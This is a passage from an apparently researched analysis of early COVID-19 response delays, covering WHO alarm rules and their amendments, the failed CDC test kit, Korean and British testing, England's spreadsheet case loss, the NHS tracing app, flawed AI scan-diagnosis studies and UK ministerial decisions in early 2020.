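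Disclosure could also be automatic, with sequencing machines uploading any unfamiliar virus to a public database unless somebody stops them. The software would be simple, but states would have to agree to it beforehand and leave it switched on during a crisis. They are still negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement's rules for sharing pathogens and sequences, and hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

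### The case for caution

Some of the slowness was deliberate. One aim of the IHR is to protect countries that report outbreaks from unwarranted restrictions on travel and trade, because a government that expects punishment for reporting will report late or not at all. If WHO raised the alarm at every cluster of pneumonia, governments would also learn to ignore it.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak is truly dangerous, *B* the harm that an early alarm would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when

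*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If missing a pandemic is 99 times as harmful as raising a false alarm, WHO should act on a probability of just over 1%. This favours early alarms for respiratory viruses, which can cause enormous harm. But the harm from a false alarm is not fixed. It includes the harm from outbreaks that governments will conceal because of what happened to the last country that reported one, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

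The choice was also harder than it looks in hindsight. SARS patients did not infect others until several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolation could contain that disease. Officials who expected a related virus to behave the same way had some reason to wait. But the new virus could spread before symptoms appeared, and from people who never developed any.

The Panel argues that WHO should apply the precautionary principle and assume that a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. Its criticism of WHO's early messages is fairly modest. It accepts that WHO warned of possible human-to-human transmission, but thinks WHO could also have told countries to assume it was happening.

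The risk of a false alarm is a weak argument against such advice, which would have used some masks and isolation rooms but closed no borders. WHO had already gone partway before 12 January. Drawing on experience with SARS and MERS, it recommended that health workers take droplet and contact precautions with patients. The risk of a false alarm is a stronger argument against declaring a PHEIC early, because governments may respond with travel bans whatever WHO recommends.

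### The amended rules

WHO's member states adopted amendments to the IHR on 1 June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. Their most visible change is a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that WHO can declare one when, among other conditions, a virus threatens to spread across borders and health systems may not cope. This level is above the PHEIC, so it does not make the first warning come any earlier.

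It may still get more attention. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024) cites a study of the laws of 48 states, which found that only eight states mentioned a PHEIC, while 18 mentioned a pandemic and 38 an epidemic. Some negotiators wanted to oblige states to write the IHR into national law, but the final text does not require it.

The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, also makes administrative changes. It provides for a National IHR Authority in each state, requires the Emergency Committee to be more open about its membership, and creates a committee of states to help put the rules into practice. That committee first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026, almost a year after the amendments took effect, with its terms of reference on the agenda. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, warned that the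 draft terms would weaken states' oversight of how the rules are carried out.

The amendments do little to fix the main problem of January 2020. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf point out that WHO still has no unrestricted right to enter a country and investigate, and cannot compel a state to comply. The wording on rapid information sharing is also weaker than the Panel wanted. A government could still repeat the delays of 2020, and WHO would have few new powers to stop it.

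The United States rejected the amendments. Its health department, HHS, objected that they expand WHO's authority and do not address political influence and censorship during outbreaks, "most notably from China". The second objection is close to one the Panel made, but the Panel concluded that WHO needed more power. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had opted out of an earlier change that shortened the waiting period for amendments from 24 months to 12, so the new rules were not due to apply to these countries until September 2026, and then only to those that had not rejected them.

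The first large test was the 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In WHO's August report, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee commended Uganda for bringing transmission under control, with no new cases since 16 July. It found the epidemic's rapid growth in the Congo to be of "grave concern". By 17 November the Congo had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026).

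The two countries had the same virus and the same international alarm but very different results, so a working alarm is evidently not enough. When WHO (2026) updated its recommendations later in November, it called for better security and faster research, neither of which depends on verifying that an outbreak exists. The committee also recognised the Congolese authorities' "major efforts", so we can probably learn little from the epidemic about how the amended rules would work on a government that preferred not to report an outbreak.

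### Classifying the delay

The first five days were mostly ordinary working time, and a perfect system might have recovered three or four of them.

The delay from 5 to 20 January was largely a decision failure in China. The authorities there controlled the case records and could have allowed publication of the genome, and nothing in the IHR prevented them from sharing either. It is unclear how much Wuhan's officials concealed from Beijing in the first week or so, but by 14 January national officials knew enough to warn their colleagues. The delay would also meet the rough test for a coordination failure, but "decision failure" is more precise because a single government had both the information and the power to act. The design of the IHR made the failure worse because it gave WHO no way to bypass that government.

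The last week is harder to judge. In July 2022 the same director-general declared mpox a PHEIC although his committee had not reached a consensus, which suggests that he could have done the same in January 2020. But he had no such precedent then, and a trip to Beijing may have seemed the best way to get more information. On balance, the delay that week was a decision failure, but a much more excusable one.

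In an interview with The Japan Times (2021), Panel member Joanne Liu blamed China for "a few days" of delay and WHO for "maybe a week". Her figure for WHO matches the gap between the two meetings. Her figure for China looks too low, because the genome alone stayed private for nine days after scientists in Wuhan had nearly all of it. She attributed a far longer delay, of four to six weeks, to the governments that heard the alarm and did little.

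## Testing, tracing and counting cases

To contain COVID-19, a government had to find infected people, reach their contacts, and count cases accurately. Some of the failures were clearly technical, such as a badly designed test and a spreadsheet that ran out of rows. These failures are the best evidence against the claim that most of the delay came from institutions waiting for one another.

### The first American test kit

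The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began designing a PCR test soon after scientists published the virus's genome. Its kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. For each stretch, it contained primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, and a probe, which glows as the copies accumulate. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus, while N3 also matched related coronaviruses. The CDC included N3 in case mutations kept the test from detecting the other two.

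The CDC started shipping test kits to state laboratories on 5 February 2020. Within days, several laboratories reported positive signals from samples that contained no virus.

*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), an internal CDC investigation, found a different fault in each of two test components. N1 was contaminated with synthetic viral DNA that CDC had made at about the same time as the kits. The investigators recognised this DNA by four distinctive letters in its sequence. N3 had a design flaw. One end of its probe stuck to one end of a primer, so the test copied the pair and glowed even when no virus was present.

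Standard software could have predicted the flaw in N3. Lee and colleagues ran the sequences through a program that estimates how strongly two strands of DNA bind. The N3 pair scored −10.09 kilocalories per mole, and they treated any score at or below −9 as a problem. The flaw was not glaring, since a pair in N1 scored −8.91 and apparently caused no false signals.

The flaw was also easy to miss in the laboratory. N3 gave a false signal in only 0.5% to 2% of wells containing just water when tested with the reagents CDC had used to validate the test, but in 97% with the kits it shipped. Lee and colleagues tested kits about one month and 21 months old and found that false signals increased with age, so the rate in February 2020 was probably lower than 97%. G2 Intelligence, a trade newsletter that relayed an investigation by National Public Radio (NPR), gives a failure rate of up to 33% in a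 last check on 6 February.

A state laboratory had to verify the kit before using it on patients. If it tested three wells of plain water, the design flaw, with a false-positive rate of 33%, would make the check fail about 70% of the time (1 − 0.67³). The contamination in N1, which produced false signals in 2% of wells, would make it fail only about 6% of the time. The design flaw was therefore probably the main reason that so many laboratories could not use the kit.

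### What went wrong inside CDC

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) gives a fuller account of how CDC came to release the kits. CDC assigned the work to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The laboratory specialised in SARS and MERS and had no procedures for manufacturing kits, so its lead scientist had to write them while making the kits. On 15 January the lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people. About 13 came, some part-time, and colleagues recalled the scientist pleading with other parts of CDC for help.

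Because CDC had no samples of the virus, it needed synthetic viral DNA to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks, so CDC had one of its laboratories make both the DNA and the test's ingredients. The laboratory normally avoided making both because of the risk of contamination, so it used separate rooms and machines. Lee and colleagues think the contamination happened later, while another CDC laboratory was checking the quality of the bulk material.

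CDC's laboratories kept their documents in two incompatible systems, and staff used about four versions of the quality-control procedure. The instructions that CDC sent to the states did not match the ones in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises tests. CDC also shipped test kits before it had finished checking them.

Accounts differ on whether anyone at CDC knew the kits were faulty before they were shipped. NPR reported that a scientist discovered the high failure rate when the kits were boxed and ready to ship, and that CDC sent them out anyway. The inspector general, citing CDC's own analysis, says staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. If NPR is right, the decision to ship the kits was a failure in addition to the technical fault.

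CDC distributed a working kit by 28 February, about three weeks after the first kit. Much of the repair was leaving out N3. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* (Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that reanalysing 2,437 specimens with N1 and N2 alone changed no positive or negative results. CDC spent most of the three weeks looking for contamination, remaking components and getting the FDA to authorise the change.

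A bounded AI service could have caught several of these mistakes. Current language models can compare four versions of a procedure in minutes, and ordinary software can check a set of primers in seconds. But a warning is useful only if somebody has to act on it, and software could not have added seven people to the lead scientist's team. CDC has since created a review board, and at least three scientists who did not help develop a test now review it before CDC shares it. CDC also asked three public health laboratories to try its later combined flu and COVID-19 test kit before it settled the design.

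### Why one bad kit stopped a country

Until state laboratories could verify the kit, the CDC's clinical laboratory was the only one in the United States able to test patients for COVID-19. Universities, hospitals and companies could also develop tests, and WHO had published a protocol on 13 January. But after the government declared an emergency in early February, these institutions needed FDA authorisation to use their own tests on patients. The FDA normally seldom enforced its review requirements on tests that a hospital had designed for its own use, so the emergency made the rules stricter in practice.

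On 29 February the FDA allowed certified laboratories to use tests they had validated themselves and apply for authorisation afterwards. By then CDC had repaired its kit. If the FDA had made this change when the first reports of the kit's failure arrived, some large hospitals could probably have begun testing two or three weeks sooner. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 38-fold in three weeks.

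The FDA had a reason to be strict. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 people, 1% of whom are infected, with a test that catches every infection but also gives a positive result for 2% of healthy people. It will report 100 true positives and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the people told to isolate will be healthy.

The FDA's later experience shows that this risk was real. According to MedTech Dive, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that the FDA made "calculated decisions" to get more tests into use, sometimes at the expense of accuracy, and that problematic tests reached the market. The FDA accepted the report's recommendations, which included a national testing strategy and formal channels for talking to laboratories. Those channels would have been useful in February 2020, when the FDA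 needed to know which laboratories had a working test.

### South Korea's approach

South Korea involved many manufacturers in testing from the start. On 27 January, its health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies back from their Lunar New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station (The Star, 2020). The officials asked the companies for a test immediately and promised quick approval. The country's disease control agency had developed a testing method using the viral genome, WHO's protocol and patients' samples, and according to Dailypharm, it disclosed the full method to manufacturers.

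The government announced its first approval, for a kit from Kogene Biotech, on 4 February. This was eight days after the meeting and one day before CDC started shipping its own kit. The two countries were therefore at the same stage in early February, and diverged only when the American kit failed.

Korean companies had technical failures too. The Japan Times (2020) notes that Kogene's kit was the only one that worked at first. If South Korea had chosen one company in January, it could easily have picked one whose kit did not work.

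Having several developers makes a country less likely to end up without a working test. If each has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of having no test falls from 50% with one developer to about 3% with five (0.5⁵). Real failures are less independent. Korean companies worked from the same published method, so an error in it could have spoiled several kits at once.

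AI may have helped Seegene, another Korean manufacturer, develop its kit faster. Seegene took two weeks to design the kit from the public genome and won approval a week later, on 12 February. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups "Establish Early COVID-19 Diagnosis System"*, company representatives credit the combination of AI and biotechnology. A faster design could have brought Seegene's kit forward by up to two weeks, but the country already had Kogene's, so this would have improved supply without changing the date of the first test.

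South Korea and the United States had similar emergency procedures for authorising tests, so the procedure itself does not explain the difference. South Korea created its procedure after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. The United States already had one, which the FDA used to authorise CDC's own kit. But Korean officials invited many companies to use theirs in January. South Korea also had an established diagnostics industry that could begin production quickly, an advantage of capacity rather than regulation.

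### Britain's missing laboratories

Britain also had a reliable test in January, as its inquiry found, but by 27 February it could run only about 2,100 tests a day, or one for every 32,000 people. On 12 March the government stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital.

The country had too few laboratories, but it also failed to use some of the equipment it had. In early April the health secretary set a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The government reported meeting it, but its count included kits that it had posted and nobody had yet returned. Much of the increase in testing came from large new laboratories, so the existing ones were evidently not enough. But the new laboratories borrowed machines from universities and research institutes, so the country already had that equipment in February, though for other uses.

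A plan for university laboratories to test patients would have had to cover machines, a supply of swabs, a safe way to handle live virus, couriers, and a computer link to return each result to the right doctor. Most of these depend on arrangements between institutions, which officials could have made in January at little cost. But there was a worldwide scramble for chemicals and swabs that spring, and agreements within Britain could not have ended it.

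More laboratories would have delayed the point at which cases exceeded testing capacity, but by less than the increase in tests might suggest. If infections double every four days, doubling the number of tests delays that point by only four days. Going from 2,100 tests a day to 100,000, an increase of nearly 50-fold, delays it by about 22 days. The delay is nearly worthless unless the government uses it to trace contacts and slow the spread. Testing capacity therefore can't be judged separately from the government's wider inaction in February.

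An AI service with a narrow set of tasks could have helped find suitable testing machines, match them with trained staff and plan courier routes. These tasks have clear inputs and outputs. But the service would have needed a list of equipment, which nobody had compiled, and an official with the authority to call on the laboratories it found.

### A spreadsheet that ran out of rows

By autumn 2020, England had plenty of tests and a national tracing service, NHS Test and Trace, with a budget of about £12 billion. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 positive cases failed to reach the service because Public Health England, which passed on laboratory results, was using an old Excel format. The format holds at most 65,536 rows, and the software dropped the rest. Staff discovered this on the night of 2 October. Patients had received their own results, but an estimated 48,000 of their contacts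 had not heard from a tracer in time.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, realised that the accident was close to an experiment. It affected some parts of England much more than others, apparently by chance. They estimated the number of late cases in each of 315 areas by comparing the date of each positive swab with the date it entered the published figures. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

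effect = (change in badly affected areas) − (change in less affected areas)

Anything that altered the epidemic equally across England, such as colder weather, cancels out. Fetzer and Graeber also controlled for more than 50 characteristics of each area, compared areas where the epidemic had followed a similar course before the error, and ran a placebo test.

An earlier version of *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021) estimated that the error led to between 126,836 and 185,188 additional cases and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. The lower figures amount to 22.5% of all cases and 30.6% of all deaths in the weeks that followed. The published version reports that prompt tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than late tracing. It warns against taking the size of the effect at face value, because infections spill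 over between areas and grow non-linearly.

The warning was justified. The lower estimate works out at eight extra cases for every case referred late to tracers. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium praised the design but cited an even higher figure, 25, and noted that each patient had only about three contacts outside the household to trace. They thought these two numbers together might imply implausibly high rates of infection and of success in reaching people.

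Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the individual patients affected instead of comparing areas. They matched the late cases to tracing records, looked up these patients' contacts and their contacts' contacts, and compared both groups with the same groups for 43,742 people who tested positive at about the same time. For the late cases, tracing took six days from the test instead of three.

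| Outcome | Late tracing | Normal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' contacts whom tracers reached | 51% | 58% |
| Infection among the contacts' own contacts outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Hospital admission among the contacts' own contacts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Only the difference in hospital admissions was too small to distinguish from chance. Deaths were too rare to support a conclusion. By the 28-day definition, there were none among the contacts' contacts after late tracing and three after normal tracing. Findlater and colleagues concluded that the delay had a limited effect on health.

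A rough calculation suggests that Fetzer and Graeber's estimate is too high. In the tracing records, about 7.5% of the patients' contacts later tested positive, which would be 3,600 of the 48,000. Suppose each of these would have infected 1.5 others, each of those another 1.5, and so on for five weekly generations:

3,600 × (1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴ + 1.5⁵) ≈ 71,000

Even if prompt tracing had stopped all 3,600 from infecting anyone, it would have prevented only a little over half of the lower estimate. Tracing actually reached 58% of contacts, usually after they had already had days to infect others.

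But Findlater and colleagues probably underestimate the harm. Their records link 15,285 late cases to only 2,702 infected contacts, or 0.18 each. The epidemic was growing at the time, so each infected person must have infected more than one other on average, which means the records miss most transmission. They omit strangers on trains and people whom patients chose not to name. Several of the investigators also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which took over from the agency that made the error. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, found the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive, and 12 of the 13 studies it considered were modelling studies.

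The error very likely caused thousands of infections, and possibly tens of thousands. A program that compared the number of rows going in with the number coming out would have caught it on the first day. It would not have needed AI or a new agreement between institutions.

### The NHS app

The NHS launched a contact-tracing app in England and Wales the day before the spreadsheet started losing cases. The app was close to a bounded digital service. Users' phones exchanged anonymous codes by Bluetooth when they were near each other. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app estimated the risk to each user whose phone had been nearby and notified those above a threshold, usually within four hours. It did this without identifying them and used the codes for nothing else.

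*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that contact tracing through the app prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The estimates range from 450,000 to 1.4 million cases prevented and from 4,600 to 13,000 deaths prevented, depending on how much people reduced their contacts after a notification.

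These figures come from a counterfactual model, and the investigators included staff of the agency responsible for the app. Estimates also depend on the method used. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* reports that, for the first three months alone, Wymant and colleagues had earlier estimated 284,000 cases by modelling and 594,000 by comparing areas statistically.

Better evidence comes from an unplanned experiment on 29 October 2020, when the developers changed the app's settings and the number of notifications per positive case rose 2.9-fold. The estimated preventive effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. If the apparent benefit had come only from app users being more careful, it should not have changed so much with the settings. The notifications were also well targeted. The odds of testing positive were always at least 2.4 times as high for recently notified users as for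 other users, and this ratio peaked at 77 in May 2021.

The size of the benefit is also plausible. Users reported about 2.1 million positive tests and agreed to tracing about half the time, so the app prevented about one infection for each person who agreed. Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate implies eight infections for each case that tracers received late, which is another reason to doubt that estimate.

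The app depended on several things outside its own code:

- **Uptake.** Both people in an encounter need the app. If a quarter of adults run it and mix at random, it can record only about 6% of encounters (0.25²). Doubling the share of users would quadruple the share of encounters.
- **Consent.** Only 40% to 55% of users who tested positive agreed to let the app notify others.
- **Quick tests.** The app can't send a notification until a laboratory returns a positive result.
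- **Adherence.** A notification prevents infections only if the person who gets it stays at home or at least meets fewer people.
- **Apple and Google.** The app used a Bluetooth system that the two companies built into their phones. The NHS had tried an earlier version without it on the Isle of Wight in May, but it worked poorly on iPhones.

Policy could raise or lower the app's benefit without any change to the software. Uptake rose in spring 2021, when people had to give their details to enter some venues and could use the app to do so. In the summer, millions of notifications led newspapers to complain of a "pingdemic", and use declined. For months, people without symptoms could not get a free PCR test after a notification.

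The app's main advantage over human tracers was that it could process any number of cases. When cases surged, the limited number of tracers reached fewer contacts for each patient. The app also reached strangers whom patients could not have named. Tracers were better at reaching children and people without smartphones, so the two methods worked best together.

### Reading scans with AI

In 2020, AI researchers contributed to testing mainly by building many programs to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. The programs were meant to give a result in seconds wherever there was a scanner, even if PCR tests were scarce. The researchers reported accuracies above 90% for many of them.

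In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for all studies from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers and reviewed in detail the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented. None of the 61 described a model that doctors could use.

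Sixteen of the 61 papers took their examples of ordinary pneumonia from a public collection of X-rays of patients aged one to five, usually without mentioning the patients' ages. Their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program could score very well by learning to distinguish adults from small children.

Other programs could learn where an image came from. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. A program could still identify which collection an image belonged to, scoring from 0.92 to almost 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If most COVID-19 images come from one collection and most healthy ones from another, a program that only recognises the collection will appear to diagnose the disease.

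Some researchers also tested their programs on images they had used for training. Public collections often contained copies of one another under new names, so a team could train on one and test on another without realizing that they overlapped. Roberts and colleagues call these collections "Frankenstein datasets". Only 13 of the 61 papers reported a test on outside data, and in one of those the outside data included the training images.

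The verdict partly reflects poor documentation, because Roberts and colleagues excluded most papers for not describing their methods fully enough for others to repeat. They say some of the excluded models may be good, but an undocumented model is of little use to a hospital that must decide whether to trust it.

The main obstacle to training programs to detect COVID-19 on scans was a lack of reliably labelled images. Roberts and colleagues considered a model at high risk of bias if it had been trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images, and at low risk only above 2,000. To label the images correctly, doctors generally need another test, such as PCR. So by the time hospitals have enough reliable images to train a program, they already have a test, and the program can at best relieve a shortage of tests. Scans also show little in people with mild infections, who spread the disease too.

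Regulators have now cleared hundreds of AI tools that read scans, mostly for familiar conditions with large collections of past images. Models already trained on many kinds of scan need fewer examples of a new disease. Current AI agents could also make most of Roberts and colleagues' checks before anyone publishes a result, such as searching for duplicate images, comparing the patients' ages, and rerunning a program with the lungs removed from the scans.

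None of this produces the first few hundred reliable images from a new outbreak. To get them, hospitals in several countries would have to agree in advance on formats, consent and privacy, and then test the program on new patients as they arrive. This takes coordination, though little by the standards of a pandemic.

### Capability, capacity or coordination

Here "capability" means technical skill, including design. A capability failure happens when people get the technical work wrong or do not yet know how to do it.

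| Failure | Main type | What a bounded AI service could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Design flaw in the US kit | Capability | Up to three weeks, if CDC had acted on a warning |
| Contamination and unfinished checks | Capacity | Little, apart from consistent documents |
| No other US tests until 29 February | Coordination | Almost nothing without permission to test |
| Too few British tests | Coordination, then capacity | Some days of planning |
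| Lost cases in England | Capability | About a week, though ordinary software was enough |
| Unusable AI diagnosis | Capability | Better programs, but little time |

The third row could also count as a decision failure. The FDA could have let other laboratories test as soon as it knew that CDC's kit had failed, but it waited three weeks to do so. Before that delay, the problem was coordination, because CDC, the FDA and the country's laboratories were all following a plan that relied on a single kit and had no substitute for it.

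The Korean case weakens the strongest apparent counterexample to the coordination claim, which is that a better test design would have prevented most of the damage in the United States. Most of the early Korean kits did not work either, but patients could still get tested because the government had asked more than 20 companies for help. Technical mistakes are normal when people design something in two weeks, and a country can survive them if it has alternatives. Better AI design tools would make such mistakes rarer, which matters most in countries that rely on one laboratory.

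The spreadsheet error is a clearer exception. The institutions had agreed on who would do what and the tracers were waiting, but a file format kept case data from reaching them. The error also lasted only about eight days, whereas the gap in American testing lasted three weeks and Britain's shortage months.

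## Deciding to act in February and March 2020

When WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020, its Emergency Committee still thought countries could stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Governments didn't need permission from WHO or their neighbours to do any of this, but most did little until March.

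### The lost month

By the time of the declaration, China had reported more than 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases, and the virus was spreading locally in at least four other countries. According to the Independent Panel, only a minority of governments then began a comprehensive response, and only a handful did so before their first confirmed case. In many countries, serious action began when hospitals were already filling up. By 11 March, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

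The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gives two reasons why governments did not act. Most did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond. And while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" seemed less damaging than restrictions. The distinction matters for AI because better information can help a government that misunderstands the threat, but may do little for one that understands it and still prefers to wait.

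Testing rules made the threat look smaller than it was. At first, most countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan. Nearly all the cases they found therefore had a link to China, and officials could easily conclude that the virus was not spreading at home.

The Panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early did much better. It lists China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam among the countries that tried aggressively to contain the virus. Several of them had suffered from SARS or MERS and had since set up clear chains of command for outbreaks. The countries with the worst results tended to deny the danger, devalue science and delay acting.

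This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the Panel chose the 28 countries partly for having the best, worst or median death rates, and then looked back at what their governments had done. Anything the successful countries shared will look like a cause of their success, including features no government could have copied in February, such as New Zealand's remoteness or South Korea's experience with MERS.

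### What British ministers knew

Britain's decisions are unusually well documented, because its inquiry heard 166 witnesses about them and could compel the government to hand over private messages. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, calls February a lost month in *Module 2 Report* (2025) and summarises the response of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as "too little, too late".

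Hallett thinks the warning signs were there once scientists knew that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. All four governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in a "reasonable worst case", the planning term for a severe but plausible scenario. They also learned that their system for testing and tracing could not cope with a pandemic. She accepts that ministers worked under extreme pressure and at first without good data, but thinks they knew enough to move faster.

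Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday. The inquiry blamed Johnson's slowness partly on "his optimism that it would amount to nothing" and partly on his other priorities.

Johnson had also heard that Britain was ready. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the health department's top official failed to correct an "overenthusiastic impression" that the health secretary had given of the department's ability to cope. Johnson therefore had a badly inaccurate picture of the country's defences, although he understood the threat roughly correctly.

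### The fatality estimate

The severity of a worst case in which 80% of people were infected depended on how many of them would die. Early reports from China gave the case fatality ratio, the share of confirmed cases who die. This was alarmingly high because hospitals there were mainly testing people with pneumonia. To predict deaths in a whole population, modellers needed the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people who die, including those with mild illness or no symptoms.

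Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, described how his team estimated infections in Wuhan in his first statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Between late January and 8 February 2020, twelve flights took foreigners home from Wuhan, and health officials tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population had the virus at the peak.

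In a city of 11 million, that is about 110,000 people. If each tests positive for 14 days, roughly 7,900 people must catch the virus every day. The team compared this figure with the official count and concluded that China was detecting 1 infection in 19 (range 1 in 10 to 1 in 35). It then scaled down its 18% estimate of the case fatality ratio to get an infection fatality ratio of 0.8% to 0.9%.

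The team published this on 11 February. British officials took four weeks to build it fully into their plans. The advice passed through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and a subgroup of modellers that reported to it.

| Date in 2020 | What happened to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Imperial publishes an IFR of 0.8% to 0.9% |
| 17 February | The modelling subgroup calls the IFR "difficult" to estimate and gives no figure |
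| 26–27 February | SAGE accepts 1% as a planning assumption |
| 1 March | Modellers and NHS leaders agree on death rates by age and a rate of hospital admission |
| After 1 March | The subgroup's consensus statement gives a range of 0.5% to 1% |
| 10 March | SAGE agrees on the final planning figures |

Ferguson says the wait until late February lasted three weeks, although by his own dates it was just over two. Some members of SAGE doubted that the estimate was reliable or would apply to Britain and did not want to depend on one team. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson blames the delay on the advisers' habit of requiring comparable estimates from several independent groups. The subgroup gave a range only after the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had produced its own figure of 0.5%, using data from the outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond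 Princess*.

Wanting a second opinion was reasonable, since one team's error could have misled the whole government. But the uncertainty was too small to matter for the decision, because no plausible estimate made the disease safe to ignore. If China was detecting 1 infection in 35, the lowest figure in Imperial's range, the infection fatality rate would still be about 0.5%. With 80% of 67 million people infected, that implies about 275,000 deaths, or nearly 140,000 if only half as many people caught the virus.

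The early estimate was also accurate. By March the team had adjusted it to 0.9% for Britain's older population. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, put the IFR in England at 1.0% at the start of the first wave. Ferguson co-authored that study, but other groups' first-wave estimates were mostly similar or somewhat higher.

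SAGE accepted the 1% estimate as part of the reasonable worst case, although Imperial considered it the most likely value. Officials tend to treat a worst case as something that probably won't happen. Ferguson thinks the worst-case label may have delayed decisions, but he admits he does not know in detail how people inside government understood the figure.

### The advice to wait

The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March, 19 days after SAGE first accepted the 1% fatality estimate, and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The estimate was therefore not the only thing delaying a decision.

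For much of that time, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, advised ministers to delay restrictions. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes the finding that, up to 14 and 15 March, they recommended waiting until infections were closer to their peak. They worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too early and lasted too long.

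On 13 March SAGE's members also agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak once restrictions ended. The concern was sensible, and a second wave did arrive that autumn. But people who caught the virus later had a better chance of surviving it. Knock and colleagues estimate that the IFR in England fell from 1.0% to 0.8% during the first wave, probably because treatment improved and hospitals came under less strain.

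The advisers' larger mistake was not expecting hospitals to be overwhelmed before the peak. The figures to correct this were available by 1 March, when modellers and NHS leaders met at Imperial. They assumed that 8% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 15% of those would need intensive care, or 1.2% of everyone infected. If 80% of the population caught the virus, more than 600,000 people would need intensive care.

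By mid-March the modellers had cut their estimate of the share of infected people needing hospital care to 4.4% and, after hearing from doctors in Italy, doubled the share of hospital patients needing intensive care to 30%. Together these changes barely altered the estimated share of infected people needing intensive care, which was now 1.3%. Yet NHS representatives did not say at SAGE until 13 March that every option short of suppression would overwhelm the health service many times over.

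SAGE did not recommend suppression sooner partly because nobody had told it what the government wanted. Ferguson says that keeping demand within the NHS's capacity had never been an aim of British pandemic planning. Planners had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would turn many patients away. If ministers had made protecting the NHS a clear objective at the start, he thinks SAGE might have recommended suppression "a little faster".

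Steven Riley argued for containment before the government changed course. In another statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson describes a paper that Riley, his colleague, sent him at the beginning of March. Riley compared 464,000 deaths with no intervention, 339,000 if a mixture of caution and mild restrictions cut transmission by a quarter, and 148 if immediate containment succeeded. The last figure depends on containment working, which was the main point in dispute. But Riley had compared the options, with a death toll for each, about two weeks before the restrictions of 16 March.

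### What a week was worth

Infections that double every four days grow about 3.4-fold in a week. Ferguson's retrospective estimate of the doubling time in mid-March is 3.7 to 4.2 days, which means infections grew between 3.2-fold and 3.7-fold per week.

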